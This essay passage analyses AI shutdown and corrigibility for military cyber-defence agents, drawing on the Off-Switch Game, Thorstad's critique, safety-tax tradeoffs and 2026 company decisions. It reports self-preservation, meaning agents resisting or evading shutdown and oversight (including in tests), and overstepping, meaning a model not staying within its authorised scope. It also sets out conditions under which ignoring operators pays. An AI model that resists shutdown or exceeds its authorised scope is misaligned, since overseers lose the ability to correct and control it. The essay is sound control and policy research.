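*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the defence agent is considering whether to disconnect a power station. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that its operators would gain 10 points and a 40 per cent chance that they would lose 10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2 points, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it leaves the decision to operators who always judge correctly, they will allow the action only when it helps, so deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its off switch, because the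 operators have information it lacks.

This reason weakens if the operators make mistakes. If they are right 70 per cent of the time, asking them is worth 3 points. At 60 per cent it is worth 2, the same as acting alone, and below that the agent does better by ignoring them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of robot uncertainty and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

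The human in the game can always answer, but the operators in the example can't always do so. Suppose they judge perfectly, their answer arrives in time with probability *q*, and the agent does nothing if it doesn't arrive. Asking is then worth 6*q* points, which is better than acting alone only if *q* is above one third. So an enemy who jams the link also removes the agent's reason to wait. This is an inference from the model, though *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) examines how the best strategy changes when sending a message lowers the payoff. The inference suggests that an agent's uncertainty can't replace a mandate that people write in advance.

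Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection. An agent might be designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction without knowing what produces it. It would be willing to learn whether stimulants or opiates work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about the mistaken goal its designers gave it.

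### Would real agents resist?

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that these arguments prove less than many people believe. Staying switched on may help an agent achieve one goal, but it may have others, such as respecting what people want. A request to stop also gives the agent new information, because people who urgently ask it to stop probably know of some danger. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which likes to pick up disgusting things on walks but drops them when told to.

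This is a good reply to the claim that resistance is almost inevitable. But Thorstad is asking whether an agent would carry on towards destroying humanity after an emphatic warning. A government also has to worry about much smaller failures, such as an agent that finishes disconnecting a power station after an officer has told it to stop. The dog's owner is also standing next to it, whereas an agent whose link is dead receives no request at all. When an enemy is faking messages, the most urgent request may be false, so an agent that obeyed anyone who sounded worried enough would be easy to defeat.

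In tests, some leading models have evaded shutdown or other oversight, although Thorstad notes that clearer instructions removed much of this behaviour. He considers the evidence far too weak to show that future systems would resist oversight when a catastrophe was at stake.

Developers can also avoid giving a model broad goals. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants the models to follow a chain of command that includes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. An agent built like this has less reason to resist its limits. But it may obey anyone who can pass for its commander, just as a PAL opens for anyone with the right code.

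### What limits cost an agent

A PAL doesn't make a bomb any less powerful, but limits can make an agent worse at its job every day.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find a similar drawback in their own solution. Designers could make a robot less certain than it should be, so that it nearly always asks for approval, but it would then be less useful. It loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from, so oversight may reduce usefulness most for the most complicated decisions.

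Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax". He gives the example of agents that researchers trained not to care how long they run, so that they would have no reason to avoid shutdown. In a simple game, an agent has two moves to collect coins but can press a button to get three more moves. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. The specially trained agent chooses at random between the short game and the long one, so on average it collects less. Its loss grows without limit as the designers add coins that can be reached only in the long game. The researchers knew this and accepted the loss for the sake of safety. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also criticises this method for its performance penalty, and proposes a way to change almost any goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts correction.

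The conflict can be even sharper for a military agent. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* expects an agent to practise "self-preservation and self-defense", which makes sense because hostile software will try to disable it. But the better the agent becomes at resisting attempts to stop it, the more important it is that it can tell its operators from the enemy.

Some limits, however, barely reduce an agent's effectiveness. If Feaver and Geers are right that defensive measures stop most attacks, staying out of foreign networks is one such limit. Waiting for approval reduces effectiveness much more, since an attack may be over within half a minute.

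### Two company decisions in 2026

Two American AI companies faced choices like this in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, February 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

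Anthropic's change resembles a state's decision to loosen control because it fears falling behind, while OpenAI gave up a product launch because the limits failed. But companies can lose customers or lawsuits, while a state can be destroyed by an enemy in half an hour. Anthropic's pledge was also a promise about its own conduct, not a limit built into a model. OpenAI's decision was about selling a model to the public, and a government under attack might have used the same model anyway.

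### Two readings of the history

On the hopeful reading, states accept limits once these are cheap, reliable and useful to the people who work under them. American commanders in Europe came to accept PALs partly because the locks let them spread their weapons out. A general might accept limits on the defence agent for a similar reason, because he would connect it to more of his network if he knew that it would stay there and stop when told to. Matheny described his proposed lock for AI as something "you would want your competitors to use", and Klyman and Piliero say that the United States shared PAL technology with the Soviet Union. Rivals could therefore gain from sharing such locks. Matheny was calling for the technology, though, not predicting that states would adopt it. That prediction is an inference from the history of PALs.

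The pessimistic reading is that states accepted limits late and then worked around them. Missiles in Turkey had no PALs during the Cuban crisis, and Blair's documents suggest that for years the Minuteman code restrained nobody. Applying this to AI is also an inference, but one that Feaver and Geers come close to making. They point out that pre-delegation spread beyond defensive nuclear weapons, and think this is even more likely with cyber weapons because they do less damage. Officers could loosen an agent's limits without touching any hardware, and if the limits slowed the agent down, they would be tempted to do so every day. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that world leaders agree that nuclear war is unacceptable, while people still disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous at all.

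Each reading probably fits a different kind of limit. States may well keep their agents out of foreign networks in peacetime, because they give up little by doing so and avoid disputes. They are much less likely to make an agent wait for approval during an attack, and if the rules require it to wait, somebody will probably find an exception.

Both readings also depend on a state being able to get a working limit if it wants one. Kennedy could order PALs because Sandia already had a switch that worked as its designers said. OpenAI apparently wanted its model to stay within its scope but couldn't make it do so reliably. A government that deploys agents with weak limits may have chosen speed over control, or it may have found that no better limits were available.
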